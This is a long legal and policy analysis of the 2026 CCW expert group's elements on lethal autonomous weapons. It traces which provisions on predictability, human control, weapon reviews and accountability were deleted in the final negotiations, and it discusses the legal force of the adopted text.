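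The July draft used "adequately" to qualify how predictable and reliable a weapon must be, but the August suggestions left the word out. On 2 September, France, Australia, Singapore and Japan supported restoring it or using "sufficiently" instead, according to the United Nations transcript. The United Arab Emirates had asked how predictable and reliable a weapon would have to be. Without a qualifier, a strict reader could say that a single error breaches the standard.

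None of the four words has a distinct legal meaning, so the objection is correct on that point. Utrecht University answered that predictability is implicit in the law, because the rules on proportionality and precautions depend on an attacker being able to foresee the effects of an attack. The CCW has also set technical standards before, including a numerical reliability requirement. Its amended protocol on mines allows no more than one in ten of certain scattered anti-personnel mines to fail to self-destruct within 30 days. The lack of an agreed meaning was therefore a better reason to define the words than to delete them.

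In den Bosch kept the four terms in his draft of 3 September because they mattered greatly to many delegations, and he added a clarification of what they meant and required in this context. Human Rights Watch reports that the adopted text contains none of them. Yu (2026), in *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'*, relays the Washington Post's account that American and Russian diplomats deleted the phrase "predictable and reliable" during the last 15 hours.

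The December draft did not contain any of the four words either, so on this point the agreed text is roughly the same as it was nine months earlier.

Utrecht University had told the group on 2 September that most of the substance of the four terms was already elsewhere in the text, and that incorporating it there would work better than listing the terms in one subparagraph. It said that the prohibition on weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate covers predictability, the provisions on testing and data bias cover reliability, and the requirement that people understand the weapon covers explainability. Traceability was the least represented, so Utrecht proposed a sentence under which states "should retain records such as operational logs". Nothing in the Chair's account of the adopted text, or in his notes on the 3 September draft, suggests that the group adopted this proposal.

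This is only partly reassuring, because a state can test a munition, find that it misidentifies one truck in three, and write that in the manual without making the munition more accurate. The adopted text can require a state to find out a munition's failure rate, but without the word "reliable" it contains no general requirement that the rate be low. Any upper limit has to come from the ordinary rules on attacks.

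### Understanding what a weapon will do

In den Bosch also weakened the requirement of understanding on 3 September, because it is hard to guarantee that someone has understood something. States now have to ensure only that a weapon's use and anticipated effects "can be understood". A clear manual and good test results might satisfy this even if an officer had not read the manual, although the measures on training should make that less likely.

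The requirement can still exclude some weapons. A state that has never tested its munition near farms cannot show that anyone could understand its effects there. Nor can a state show this for a system that keeps learning after its last test, because the results apply to an earlier version. After the software update, the army would need new figures before its commander could understand the munition's effects in the square, whether or not it conducted a new legal review.

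A government may say that the effects "can be understood" if the manufacturer's engineers can interpret the test data, even if the commander cannot. The sensible reading is that the people who decide on an attack must be able to understand the effects, because they have to apply the law. The December draft suggested this reading by placing the training of commanders and operators directly under this requirement.

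### Who is responsible?

The December section on accountability opened with the principle that states, parties to a conflict and individuals remain responsible for their decisions about autonomous weapons, "since responsibility and accountability cannot be transferred to machines". Stop Killer Robots welcomed this sentence in *Box V* (2026), and Peru and Mozambique supported the principle on 2 September. Under this principle, neither a state nor an officer can answer a complaint about a bombed farm by blaming the software. Investigators still have to work out which person is responsible, because the principle only rules out the machine.

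The next paragraph required states to ensure individual accountability, including by operating the weapons within "a responsible chain of human command and control". Ukraine wanted to specify accountability for the use of weapons, and considered a reference to their development unnecessary because the paragraph on reviews covered that stage. The observer organisation IHLYI argued for a broader view, saying that people in private companies who design, program or test a weapon may also be individually responsible if their conduct meets the standards for responsibility under international law.

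Two further paragraphs in December required states to take "all appropriate steps" to prevent and suppress violations, and to ensure "effective internal mechanisms" for investigation, reporting and appropriate action after incidents that may involve violations of IHL. On 2 September, Peru was willing to drop the word "internal", while Mozambique stressed that each state should decide how to implement the mechanisms. Ukraine argued that these duties are customary law and do not fall exclusively within a state's internal jurisdiction.

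The Chair moved towards the position of the more cautious governments. According to the United Nations transcript, he amended both paragraphs on 3 September "to better reflect varying national obligations under IHL". He also cut the paragraph on investigations to its essentials, "without dictating or interfering in internal matters".

National obligations vary less than this suggests. Every state has joined the four Geneva Conventions of 1949, which already require it to prosecute the gravest violations and suppress the others. The looser wording does not release any government from these main duties. But the text now contains less of a common standard for investigating autonomous weapons, which makes it harder to tell a government that its procedures fall short.

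The wording on accountability also seems to have been loosened. The December draft used "must" in three accountability paragraphs. When Türkiye listed the paragraphs containing "must" on 4 September, only two, 41 and 42, came after the paragraph on legal reviews. If the list was complete, at least one of the three accountability paragraphs had lost the word or disappeared.

### One mistaken strike

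Suppose the army installs the update without a new review. The manufacturer compared the two versions only on launchers, so the commander still believes that the munitions mistake one truck in fifty for a launcher. One munition hits a truck carrying grain and kills the driver.

The army first has to learn that this happened. Nobody was watching the munition, and the commander may assume from an explosion at the right time that it destroyed a launcher. She finds out two days later, when a neighbour posts photographs and an officer compares the location with the strike records.

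The army then has to decide whether to investigate. The December draft covered incidents that "may involve violations of IHL". A mistaken strike is not automatically a violation, and the commander may have acted lawfully if she took every feasible precaution. But nobody can tell whether the precautions were adequate without investigating, so a civilian death that the planners did not expect should be enough to start an inquiry. An army could instead call the strike a malfunction and not investigate, but that would be a poor reading of the draft.

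The investigators next need to know why the munition selected the truck. As Conn (2025) points out, the parts of such a system are linked, so an error in one may cause errors in another. Mud on the lens may have blurred the picture, or an old map may have put the road outside the farmland. The best test is to run the munition's last picture through both versions of the software. If the old version rejects the truck and the new one accepts it, the update is almost certainly the cause.

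This takes a few minutes if the army has kept the picture and both versions. The explosion destroyed the munition's memory, so the picture exists only if the munition had already transmitted it and someone stored it. Utrecht's proposed sentence on operational logs would have had armies plan for this. Without such records, the investigators may have only the mission plan and what the people involved remember.

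Suppose they do find the picture and the update was the cause. The commander relied on an official error rate that she had no reason to doubt. The officer who approved the update never asked how it performed on trucks, and the legal reviewers never saw it. The engineer who retrained the software did what the contract required. War crimes generally require intent, or at least awareness of the risk, so a court might convict none of them.

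The state's own responsibility is easier to establish. A state is responsible for the conduct of its armed forces, and checking new targeting software against civilian vehicles was surely feasible. If failing to do so breached the rule of precautions, the state owes reparation even if no individual is guilty. The driver's family may still struggle to obtain it. The "internal" mechanisms in the December draft allowed the army to investigate itself, and the word "reporting" did not clearly require it to tell the family anything. IHLYI urged states to make it easier for victims to bring claims in civil courts, but the December draft had no provision on compensation.

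The army would also have to prevent a similar strike. Under the December wording, "appropriate action" could include withdrawing the update, warning other units and disciplining the officer who approved it. The manufacturer would presumably add pictures of tarpaulins to its training data and send a corrected version. The army would then have to decide whether that version needed a legal review.

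## How the last-night changes were made and what they have in common

On the morning of Thursday 3 September, most of the governments that spoke were willing to adopt the draft they had just received, or something very close. South Korea's delegate said the group had arrived and was no longer "almost there". Canada could accept the text as it stood and France could live with it, according to the United Nations transcript. That draft still included the ethical considerations, the four technical terms and the review of modified weapons. All of these were removed over the next day and a half, mostly in meetings with no public record.

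### From Thursday morning to Saturday

Switzerland's delegate spoke first and called the draft a possible "landing zone", although it fell short of what his government wanted. He considered the text the minimum already and warned that "any further deletion or dilution of substantive elements would risk upsetting that balance". Brazil called further dilution untenable, and Belgium said that any further changes should strengthen the text.

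The United States and Russia spoke last that morning, and both were friendly. The US delegate was content with the draft's mix of prohibitions and regulations and its value as a basis for further work. He said the remaining task was to state the law correctly, which he called "a technical exercise". Russia's delegate considered the draft a step in the right direction but wanted more fine-tuning and time to study the new passages. In den Bosch agreed that the law had to be right but cautioned against too much zeal ("pas trop de zèle").

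That afternoon the group went through the text paragraph by paragraph, except for the definition and the paragraphs on the human role. The Chair had reserved the human role for an informal meeting in the evening. According to the United Nations transcript of the opening day, he had planned two such meetings for the week, on Tuesday and Thursday. He added one on Wednesday and needed another on Friday.

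UNODA lists no formal session for Friday morning. The public recording of the afternoon session lasts nine minutes. In it, the Chair, In den Bosch, read out his understandings of the definition, and Türkiye's delegate gave a statement she had written for the adoption, explaining that she would not be able to deliver it at that point. In den Bosch then stopped the clock and asked the parties to return at 7.30 p.m. to Room 3, where they had held their informal talks. They adopted the report in the early hours of Saturday.

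The shift in paragraph numbers shows that the elements were already two paragraphs shorter by Friday afternoon, before the clock stopped. "The last night" therefore refers loosely to changes that delegates made between Thursday and early Saturday.

### The Washington Post's account

The fullest account of those hours is a Washington Post article of 26 September, based on three people familiar with the talks and on documents the newspaper had seen. According to the article, as quoted by NV, US and Russian diplomats "hammered away at the document" for roughly 15 hours. Each country had about ten lawyers, nearly twice the presence of other delegations, and they made changes so quickly that smaller delegations "were left dizzied". IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), also citing the Post, adds that the UN's cameras were off and that civil society observers had to leave.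 The US State Department, the Russian foreign ministry and the United Nations did not respond to the newspaper's questions.

Fifteen hours before the early hours of Saturday is roughly late Friday morning. That fits UNODA's calendar, which lists nothing for that morning, and the shorter text that Türkiye had in the afternoon.

Several parts of this account have independent support. Human Rights Watch had already named Russia and the United States among the states that insisted on weakening the text. A week after the adoption, Austria told the preparatory committee that "a few delegations" had proposed changes at the last minute, some of them fundamental, according to the United Nations transcript, but did not name them. Ireland, Panama and Cuba each confirmed some of the deletions.

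Only the Post reports the 15 hours, the number of lawyers and the confusion of the smaller delegations. It is also the only source for the claim that the two countries removed a requirement for people to verify targets identified by AI. That requirement is probably the human assessment of legal obligations. The Post's sources are anonymous. Observers had left the room, so Human Rights Watch must also have relied on what delegates told it, and the two accounts may share some sources.

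Russia's role is harder to trace than the United States'. The US delegation had objected in open session to several of the provisions that were later cut. Russia's best-documented interventions that week concerned the definition and the style of the prohibitions, and it had even proposed adding a passage on the risk of civilian casualties. It may well have pressed for cuts on Friday, as both accounts report, but no public evidence links it to any specific cut except the few that the Post attributes to both countries.

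Negotiating behind closed doors was less unusual than it sounds. The Chair had held informal talks among the parties all week, and governments often find it easier to give up a position when they are not being filmed. But nobody outside the room can check who proposed a change or what reason they gave.

Speed was probably the greater problem. Suppose someone proposes at midnight that people should assess a weapon's "anticipated effects" instead of "legal obligations". A delegation with ten lawyers can have one compare the phrase with earlier reports while another drafts a reply. A diplomat attending alone has to decide within minutes whether the change matters, and may have nobody awake at home to ask.

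The consensus rule gives every party the same veto, so that diplomat could in principle have blocked the change. But a veto is most useful to a government that would not mind leaving without a report. Switzerland had said on Thursday that further cuts would put the whole package in jeopardy, yet it joined the consensus on a text with many more cuts. It wanted a result after three years of work, and the governments asking for deletions presumably knew that. "After a few nights rest", Germany's delegate called the outcome excellent given the many ways the process could have been derailed.

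### What changed, and when

The table lists the main changes to the definition, the prohibitions, the human role, and the provisions on review and accountability. "Thursday draft" means the revision the Chair circulated on 3 September. The last column names governments that had openly asked for a change or objected to the provision, though they may not have proposed the final edit.

| Provision | Outcome | When | Who had wanted a change |
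|---|---|---|---|
| **Definition** | | | |
| Reference to lethal force | Added, probably kept | 31 August | Russia; the United States, India and Israel proposed the milder wording |
| "Is capable of" | Added | By Friday afternoon | Russia, the United Kingdom and Ireland had asked for "can" |
| **Prohibitions** | | | |
| Weapons that nobody can use lawfully | Kept, probably reworded | By Friday afternoon | Russia |
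| Weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit | Deleted | After Thursday afternoon | The United States wanted significant edits |
| Manufacture, stockpiling and transfer | Deleted | Thursday draft | The Chair, because states disagreed over "shall" |
| "International law, in particular IHL" | Narrowed | Thursday draft | The United States, with British and Canadian support; Israel |
| **Human role** | | | |
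| "Human judgement and control" | Order reversed | 11 August | Israel and others |
| Cap on the number of engagements | Probably deleted | 11 August | The Chair, who thought it redundant; Türkiye |
| Human assessment of legal obligations | Probably deleted or replaced | After Thursday morning | The United States; Israel |
| Ethical considerations | Deleted | After Thursday morning | Israel |
| Limit on changes to mission parameters | Deleted | After Friday afternoon | The United States, Israel and China |
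| **Review and accountability** | | | |
| Legal review of new weapons | Kept, tied to existing obligations | August to Thursday | Türkiye |
| Review of modified weapons | Deleted | After Thursday morning | Unnamed delegations |
| Predictability, reliability, traceability, explainability | Deleted | After Thursday morning | The United States and Russia, according to the Post, for the first two |
| References to design and development | Deleted | After Thursday morning | Türkiye, for one of them |
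| Investigation of incidents | Narrowed | Thursday draft | The Chair, to avoid interfering in states' internal matters |
| Measures against bias | Kept | | |

Three of these deletions are missing from Human Rights Watch's list, so a provision may have been deleted even if it is not listed there. Delegates disclosed the three in statements to the preparatory committee. Brazil and the ICRC regretted the loss of the prohibition on weapons with unpredictable effects. Ireland named the review of modified weapons as a deletion. Norway said that the final text lacked the requirement for a human to authorise material changes to mission and target parameters.

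The commander with the twelve munitions therefore has more freedom than Human Rights Watch's list suggests. The adopted elements do not specifically forbid the munitions from enlarging their own search area, or call for a new review after an update that makes them mistake more trucks for launchers. They also lack the specific ban on using weapons whose effects she cannot foresee, although the ordinary law of armed conflict still applies to her attack.

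The mission-parameter limit was still in the text when Türkiye spoke on Friday afternoon, according to the United Nations transcript, so the group must have removed it in the last few hours before adoption. The change to the prohibition on unpredictable weapons is harder to date. Türkiye also mentioned a paragraph 32, the prohibition's old number, but another paragraph may already have had that number by then.

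The Chair, by contrast, circulated his own cuts in writing and gave reasons for the main ones, and delegates could answer him on camera, as at least eight did over manufacture and transfer. But he was mostly responding to objections from governments whose consent he needed, often the same ones that pressed for changes later. For example, his Thursday draft used the American compromise on the legal standard, "international law applicable in armed conflict". Human Rights Watch says states insisted on narrowing the standard from international law to IHL only, but Brazil, Ireland and In den Bosch all still used the draft's broader phrase when they described the adopted report.

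### What the deleted provisions share

One possible explanation is that the group removed whatever went beyond existing law. This fits the mission-parameter limit, since no general rule of IHL requires a person to authorise a change to a weapon's instructions. It also fits ethical considerations, which are not law.

It doesn't fit the prohibition on weapons with unpredictable effects well. Brazil's delegate said that the final version "fell short of recognizing obligations derived from existing IHL", and gave this prohibition as his main example. Two days before the adoption, Panama had also defended it as existing law, an application of the ban on indiscriminate weapons and attacks, according to the United Nations transcript. The requirement to anticipate effects was more explicit than the rule in Additional Protocol I, but most of its substance was not new. The United States, unlike Russia,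 has not joined that protocol, which may explain American caution about the wording.

Another possibility is that the major powers wanted to keep technical standards out of a legal text. The four deleted terms support this, as does France's statement to the committee that the report lacks legal reviews for modified systems, limits on changes to mission parameters, technical details of testing and evaluation, and the practical implementation of accountability. But the group kept the measures against bias, which are as technical as anything it removed. The United States had suggested wording on the connection between accountability and automation bias, so it evidently did not object to every technical idea.

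The better explanation is that most of the deleted provisions would have let someone examine a particular weapon or procedure and find that it fell short. An inspector can check whether a munition can change its own search area, whether lawyers reviewed the latest software, or whether engineers can reconstruct a strike. It is much harder to show that a government has failed to uphold "control and human judgement". The ICRC made a similar criticism, telling the committee that the report restates general principles of IHL but does not turn them into the specific guidance developers and users need. It called this "a missed opportunity".

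This explanation also has exceptions. "Due regard for ethical considerations" was about the vaguest phrase in the draft, and no inspector could have measured compliance with it. It was probably dropped because Israel and the United Arab Emirates had expressed worries about its legal meaning. The references to design and development determined how early the other provisions would apply, and set no standard themselves.

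The cuts also did more damage together than each would have done alone. Utrecht University had offered the reassurance that other paragraphs covered most of the substance of the four technical terms, but this relied partly on the prohibition on unpredictable weapons and the limit on changes to mission parameters, which were also cut. The requirement that people can understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects remains, and it now has to cover much of what the deleted provisions around it covered.

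### The reasons, and the replies

The US delegate explained the changes to the preparatory committee by saying that the last week had identified "issues on which the group simply needs more time". He gave two examples: how existing IHL rules apply to the use of autonomous weapons, and when and how states should review modified systems. He did not say that any of the deleted ideas were wrong.

For modified weapons this is fairly convincing. The Chair had changed the threshold for a new review twice within a few months, and on 2 September some delegations still wanted no such provision. Norway, which regretted the cuts, also said that a number of important measures "did not reach sufficient maturity in time". France wanted experts to discuss the missing items in more depth.

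Lack of time is a less convincing explanation for leaving out the duty to anticipate a weapon's effects, which had been in the draft since at least December and which the ICRC said had found broad support throughout the mandate. Lack of time can explain why a group leaves out a disputed paragraph. But if a few states propose fundamental changes on the last day, as Austria complained, they have helped to create the shortage. Austria's complaint applies less to the deletion of the mission-parameter limit. The US delegation had raised concerns about that limit for months, according to the United Nations transcript of 1 September, so the other delegations should have known it was at risk.

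Russia gave a broader reason. It told the committee that international law already applies in full to these weapons, that it saw no convincing case for additional "preventive" restrictions, and that states should choose their own methods of control. This reasoning would justify removing almost any new measure, however much time the group had, but not a prohibition that mostly restates the law Russia considers sufficient.

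Most replies were polite, because the governments that regretted the cuts also wanted to defend the result. Austria called the outcome "quite below our expectations" but said agreement on the core elements was no minor feat. Switzerland regretted that the group could not keep some elements that Switzerland considers central, and asked to keep discussing them.

Panama was more specific, regretting the loss of the ethical considerations and of guidance on how to apply human judgement and control in practice. Its delegate also insisted that nobody may interpret the elements in a way that conflicts with existing law, especially the bans on indiscriminate weapons and attacks. That was a sensible precaution, because when a group deletes a rule its members had discussed for months, a government may later cite the deletion as evidence that the rule never existed.

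The campaign groups were blunter. Nicole van Rooijen, the director of Stop Killer Robots, told the Post that the United States and Russia can block any significant progress by the large majority of states that want a binding treaty. Maat for Peace, an organisation that observed the talks, asked the committee to restore the technical terms, the human authorisation of changes to a weapon's objectives and the legal review after modifications. Its list closely matches those of Ireland, Norway and France, so none of them is likely to have misremembered what the group cut.

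### The Pentagon's own directive

The US armed forces already have rules that resemble many of the deleted provisions. These rules are in Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon reissued in January 2023. According to IANS's summary, the directive requires appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force.

The Pentagon's directive requires developers to design autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise that judgement, while the Geneva text no longer refers to design. The directive also requires realistic testing, and new tests after changes to a system, to make sure that its safety features still work. The new tests would probably catch a software update that made a munition worse at recognising trucks, though they are not the same as a new legal review.

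The limit on mission parameters matches the directive even more closely. Under the directive, a weapon must complete its engagements within a time frame and geographic area consistent with the intentions of its commander and operator. If it cannot, it must end the engagement or request further input from an operator. A munition built to that standard could not extend its search by another 36 square kilometres on its own.

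Weapons that use AI must also follow the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, which include traceability and reliability. The directive matches least well on the human assessment of targets, because "appropriate levels" of judgement can mean very little supervision of a particular strike, and the directive does not require a person to approve each target.

The United States can therefore hardly have considered these ideas unworkable in general, so it must have objected to putting them in an international text. The Pentagon can amend its own directive at any time, and the deputy secretary of defense can waive the special review of new autonomous weapons in cases of urgent military need. But a government cannot amend an international text alone, and other states may quote even a non-binding one when they accuse its forces of carelessness.

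Deletion was not necessary to address that worry, which is reasonable for a country whose forces are often at war. On Thursday the US delegate had asked only that the text state legal principles accurately and clearly mark anything that was not a legal principle. The group's mandate covered "other possible measures" as well as elements of an instrument. Delegates could have listed traceability, or testing after modifications, as good practice under that heading and stated that no legal obligation followed.

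The directive is under revision. The 90 days that President Trump allowed for the update had run out by late September, but IANS reported on 27 September that the Pentagon had not yet released the new version. Unless the Pentagon had suspended the 2023 rules, they still applied to US forces while the US delegation negotiated in Geneva.

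## What legal force the text has

The report creates no new legal obligations for states. Some of its sentences describe duties that states already have under older treaties or customary law, and a state that ignores one of those duties violates that treaty or custom. If an army fires into a village with a weapon that nobody can aim, it violates the ban on indiscriminate attacks, as it would have before the group met.

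Several governments said much the same during the negotiations. According to the United Nations transcript of 3 September, France described the text as a compilation of elements that could later make up an instrument. Portugal said the group was "not codifying or developing new international law".

### Four kinds of document

States could put the same sentence, for example that armies should test their software for bias, into four kinds of document.

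An expert group's report records what the delegations could accept. It goes to the governments that set up the group, which may adopt the ideas, change them or do nothing.

The group recommended that a Review Conference, the CCW's main decision-making meeting, endorse the elements. Endorsement would make it harder for a government to dismiss them as the work of a subsidiary body. But the convention does not let the conference impose new rules on states without their consent, so provisions worded with "should" would still be recommendations.

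In a political declaration, governments promise each other to behave in a certain way but take on no legal obligation. The United States launched one on the military use of AI in February 2023, and more than 50 states had endorsed it by the end of 2024. Its measures include making sure that a government's own defence personnel can audit how developers built a military AI system, which goes further than the Geneva text. A declaration can go further because governments that dislike it can stay out, whereas the expert group needed Russia's consent.

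A protocol binds the states that join it, and the other members can demand that a violator stop and make good the damage.

### "Must", "should" and "shall"

On the afternoon of 4 September, at least six paragraphs of the draft contained "must", including the one on legal reviews, under which states must review new weapons in accordance with their legal obligations. A state that is party to Additional Protocol I breaches Article 36 of that protocol if it buys a loitering munition without any review, but it does not commit a second breach by disregarding the report.

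"Should" introduces a recommendation, and the provision on preventing and reducing bias still used this word in the last week of negotiations. Skipping this work is therefore not a violation in itself, but it may count against an army after a strike on a farm truck, because the law requires attackers to take feasible precautions and a check for bias was probably feasible. The army's lawyers would have to explain why it ignored a measure that its own government had accepted.

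Treaties usually use "shall" to state an obligation. The paragraph that In den Bosch later deleted from the December 2025 draft said that states "shall refrain from manufacturing" weapons that nobody can use lawfully. That sentence would have bound nobody in an expert group's report, but in a protocol it would have put a member in breach as soon as its factory started production, even if no soldier ever fired the weapon.

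Much of the text does not depend on any of these verbs. The definition only describes a type of weapon, so a state cannot violate it. The legal force of the paragraphs on control and human judgement is less clear, because the Chair calls them a requirement and several governments do not.

### Türkiye's statement

Türkiye explained its reading of the text in more detail than any other government in the public sessions of the final week. According to the UN transcript for the afternoon of 4 September, Türkiye was ready to join the consensus on the understanding that the elements neither create new obligations nor change existing ones. Its delegate called the qualifiers in paragraph 46(a), the recommendation on endorsement, "essential for us to join consensus".

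She said "must" reflects existing obligations and applies to each state only to the extent of that state's own obligations. Delegates kept changing the text that night, but she had introduced her list of six paragraphs with "including but not limited to", so Türkiye's understanding presumably covers every "must" in the adopted version, whatever its paragraph number.

She then said that Türkiye accepted the text as "a technical reference", and that this did not mean it regarded these formulations as settled customary law. Customary law consists of unwritten rules that arise when states generally behave in a certain way because they believe the law requires it, and it applies to a state whatever treaties that state has joined.

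Türkiye also stated that the references to control and human judgement set no new legal standard beyond existing international humanitarian law (IHL) and do not require constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. It said nothing in the report affects legitimate research and industrial activity or obliges a state to share source code or training data.

The delegate asked for the statement to go into the meeting record and onto the convention's website. In den Bosch agreed, and nobody else spoke.

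Türkiye's statement matters mainly as evidence, because nobody can now cite Türkiye's consent to the report as proof that it accepted a new rule. Lawyers would not call the statement a reservation, since a reservation modifies a state's obligations under a treaty and the report is not a treaty. The statement doesn't settle what the text means for the other 127 parties, and their silence that afternoon did not mean they agreed with Türkiye.

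Türkiye's reading of "must" is hard to fault, since an expert group cannot make law. Its reading of control and human judgement is more debatable. Türkiye is right that the text sets no new standard, but that leaves open how much control the existing standard requires.

### States outside Additional Protocol I

About 174 states have joined Additional Protocol I, which contains the most detailed treaty rules on attacks and weapons reviews. States that have not joined, including the United States and Türkiye, are bound by customary law and the other treaties they have joined. They watch for any text that might present the protocol's rules as binding on all states.

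The difference is small for the basic rules. In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice described the rule of distinction and the ban on unnecessary suffering as "intransgressible principles of international customary law". A government cannot exempt itself from these rules by making a statement, and Türkiye did not claim that it could.

The difference is larger for legal reviews. Suppose Germany, which has joined the protocol, and Türkiye, which has not, both buy the munition that mistakes farm trucks for rocket launchers without a legal review. Germany has violated Article 36. Türkiye can argue that it never accepted that article and that customary law doesn't impose the same duty. If both armies then launch the munition over farmland without considering what it might hit, both violate the general duty to take precautions, which binds both states because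 it is customary law.

The protocol's finer details fall between these two cases. The United States, for example, accepts a general duty to take feasible precautions but does not treat every sentence of the protocol as customary law. If the report had said without qualification that all states must do what the protocol requires, other governments could have argued that the United States and Türkiye had accepted those details. Türkiye's statement and the qualifier in the paragraph on reviews guard against this argument.

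The caution was reasonable, but it means a soldier or engineer who reads "must" in the report cannot tell from the word whether it applies to their own country. They still have to know which treaties the country has joined and what its government accepts as customary international law, as they did before the report.

### As a guide to what a treaty means

Non-binding texts sometimes gain legal weight later. Under Article 31(3) of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, anyone interpreting a treaty must take into account any later agreement between its parties about what it means. They must also consider how the parties have since applied the treaty, if that practice shows that the parties agree on its meaning.

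The later agreement need not be binding. In its 2014 judgment on Japanese whaling, the International Court of Justice said that recommendations of the International Whaling Commission may help to interpret the whaling convention if the members adopted them by consensus or unanimously. It declined to treat resolutions that Japan had not supported as a later agreement on the convention's interpretation. This reasoning initially favors the Geneva text, since none of the 128 parties objected to it.

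It is much less clear which treaty the text would interpret. The CCW has no article on autonomous weapons. Additional Protocol I contains the relevant rules, but at least four of the CCW's parties have not joined it, so at most 124 states belong to both treaties. About 50 parties to the protocol therefore had no part in the decision, and the expert group could hardly agree on their behalf what the protocol means.

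The governments taking part also disclaimed any such intention. Switzerland, which wanted a stronger text, said on 3 September that it would check whether the draft preserved existing obligations "without weakening, qualifying, or interpreting them". In March, Belgium had hoped for a report that would not require every delegation "to actively or positively endorse every word", according to the UN transcript. The UN's International Law Commission concluded in 2018 that a decision by consensus counts as an agreement on interpretation only if it expresses agreement in substance. A state that merely refrained from objecting to a sentence has not clearly agreed with its substance.

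State practice is no easier to establish. Armies work mostly in secret, so outsiders could seldom show that states apply a treaty the way the report describes.

The record of the negotiations could become more useful if states ever write the elements into a protocol, because Article 32 of the Vienna Convention lets lawyers consult a treaty's preparatory work when its wording is ambiguous. The adopted definition may well be ambiguous. As Sari quotes it in EJIL: Talk!, it covers a system capable of engaging a target "in a way that results in loss of life", a phrase that replaced "with lethal force" in the August draft. The new phrase might seem to require an actual death, but the Chair said on 4 September that "is capable of" also governs the manner of engagement. A future court could use his explanation to conclude that a weapon able to kill is covered even if it only wounds somebody. The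 definition may still exclude a weapon that can maim but not kill, which the Chair's earlier definition of lethal force would have included.

### As evidence of custom

A rule becomes customary international law when states generally follow it and believe the law requires them to. A text that all the major military powers have accepted can be evidence of that belief. The paragraphs that restate old rules further confirm that states accept those rules as law. No government could now easily argue that international humanitarian law does not apply to a weapon because software picks the target, though hardly any government argued that before.

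The text is poor evidence that any new rule has become customary law. In the 1996 nuclear weapons case, the International Court of Justice found that a long series of General Assembly resolutions calling the use of nuclear weapons illegal fell short of proving a customary ban, partly because many states had voted against them or abstained. No state voted against the Geneva text, but Türkiye made a statement on custom, the United States holds that control and human judgement are not legal standards of their own, and Russia holds that each state should choose its own methods of control. Three governments cannot always prevent a custom from forming, but these three are among the states whose practice would matter most, because they build or use such weapons.

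If armies spent the next decade limiting the area and duration of every autonomous attack, and said they did so because the law required it, those limits might become customary law. A state that objects consistently while a rule is forming can usually avoid being bound by it. Türkiye's statement would help it claim this exemption, but it would have to keep objecting.

### Manuals and contracts

A government can also make the elements binding on its own armed forces and suppliers without waiting for a treaty. If a defence ministry copies a measure into a military manual or a standing order, an officer who ignores it may face discipline. The ministry can also write the measure into a purchase contract, in which case a manufacturer that ignores it may not get paid.

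For example, the army with the twelve munitions could require the supplier to test each software update on farm vehicles and hand over the results. The contract would have to state this requirement, since the report does not oblige anyone to share test data. The contract would then legally bind the supplier, even though the Geneva text is not legally binding.

Research institutes were already preparing for this during the negotiations. According to UNODA, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute presented a study of military AI procurement in March 2026 and argued that procurement is when armed forces specify how people will interact with a system, conduct legal reviews and check that it works. The same week, the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, introduced a field manual with realistic scenarios on land, at sea and in the air, each with questions to guide a state's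 legal analysis.

Belgium told the group in March that commanders want a clear framework because they will have to answer for mistakes, and that developers and manufacturers face similar questions about whether they took due care. A court deciding whether a manufacturer was careless might consider a text accepted by 128 governments, but it would be free to ignore it.

This route is weak because each government selects what it likes. The adopted elements are vague, so even a ministry that copied them faithfully would have to add its own figures for search areas and error rates. It may also have its own definitions. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 covers weapons that select and engage targets, whether or not they also identify them. As Sari notes, it defines an operator as a person who operates a platform or weapon system. The United States could keep these definitions and still say that it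 follows the Geneva text. Even so, manuals and contracts are the most likely way for the elements to affect a real weapon soon, because a willing government needs nobody else's consent.

### The 2019 principles and the 2023 conclusions

The group had agreed on non-binding texts before, and their history is a fair guide to what may happen to this one. It adopted ten guiding principles in 2018 and added an eleventh, on the interaction between people and machines, in 2019. The annual meeting of the CCW's parties endorsed all eleven that November. Governments then wrote commentaries on applying them, but the principles never became a treaty.

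The 2023 conclusions were meant to go further. Pakistan's delegate, who attended his first session that year, recalled delegates asking each other at one or two in the morning whether they could accept one passage after another. "We ended up deleting almost everything from the report", he told the group in March 2026, and he asked it not to let that happen again.

| Subject | 2019 principles | 2023 conclusions | 2026 elements |
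|---|---|---|---|
| Definition | None | None | Paragraph 25 |
| Human role | Interaction between people and machines should ensure lawful use | Control is needed to comply with the law | Control and human judgement, and how people exercise them |
| Unlawful weapons | States must determine whether a new weapon would be unlawful | States must not deploy a system that cannot comply with the law | States must not use such a system |
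| Limits on targets, time and area | None | States should set them when necessary | Probably kept in some form |
| Design and development | Risk assessment should be part of both | States must comply with the law throughout a weapon's life cycle | References removed |

The new text repeats some of what remained in the 2023 report. On 3 September, In den Bosch described his list of measures for human control as essentially the language of that report, with clarifications "to make it operational". The definition is the clearest addition, since neither earlier text had one. The 2026 elements also give more detail on how people exercise control, and include measures against bias and a requirement that people can understand a weapon's effects.

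In March the delegations discussed whether to attach the elements to the report as an annex, as they had done with the guiding principles. Austria and Pakistan leaned towards an annex, Russia wanted the elements in the conclusions without subsections, and France could accept either. The elements went into the conclusions as subsection A. The placement makes no legal difference, although an annex is easier to detach and quote. At the March stage, In den Bosch also planned to leave out any recommendations on future work. The request for endorsement was added later, which was a gain for the governments that wanted to build on the text.

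The older principles remain valid, as In den Bosch told India during the last session, and they cover some points that the newer text doesn't. Armenia, which wanted the 2026 draft to mention diversion, can still cite the 2019 principle that states should consider the risks of proliferation and of terrorists acquiring such weapons. A government that wants engineers to assess risks during design can also cite the 2019 principles.

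The 2019 principle on legal reviews also covers the "study, development, acquisition, or adoption" of a new weapon, qualified by each state's obligations under international law. Türkiye joined the consensus on that principle in 2019, but in 2026 it asked the group to delete the same phrase from the new text.

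## From the September text to a possible treaty

The expert group recommended that the Seventh Review Conference, which met in Geneva ten weeks later, "consider and endorse" the set of elements and decide by consensus on "the possible modalities of the future work of the Group".

Neither recommendation mentions negotiations, so the parties still had to decide in November whether to negotiate, what kind of document to write and when to finish it. Governments that wanted a treaty could argue that elements of an instrument are of little use until somebody writes the instrument, and those that preferred to keep talking could reply that any endorsement would be "without prejudice to the result of future discussions".

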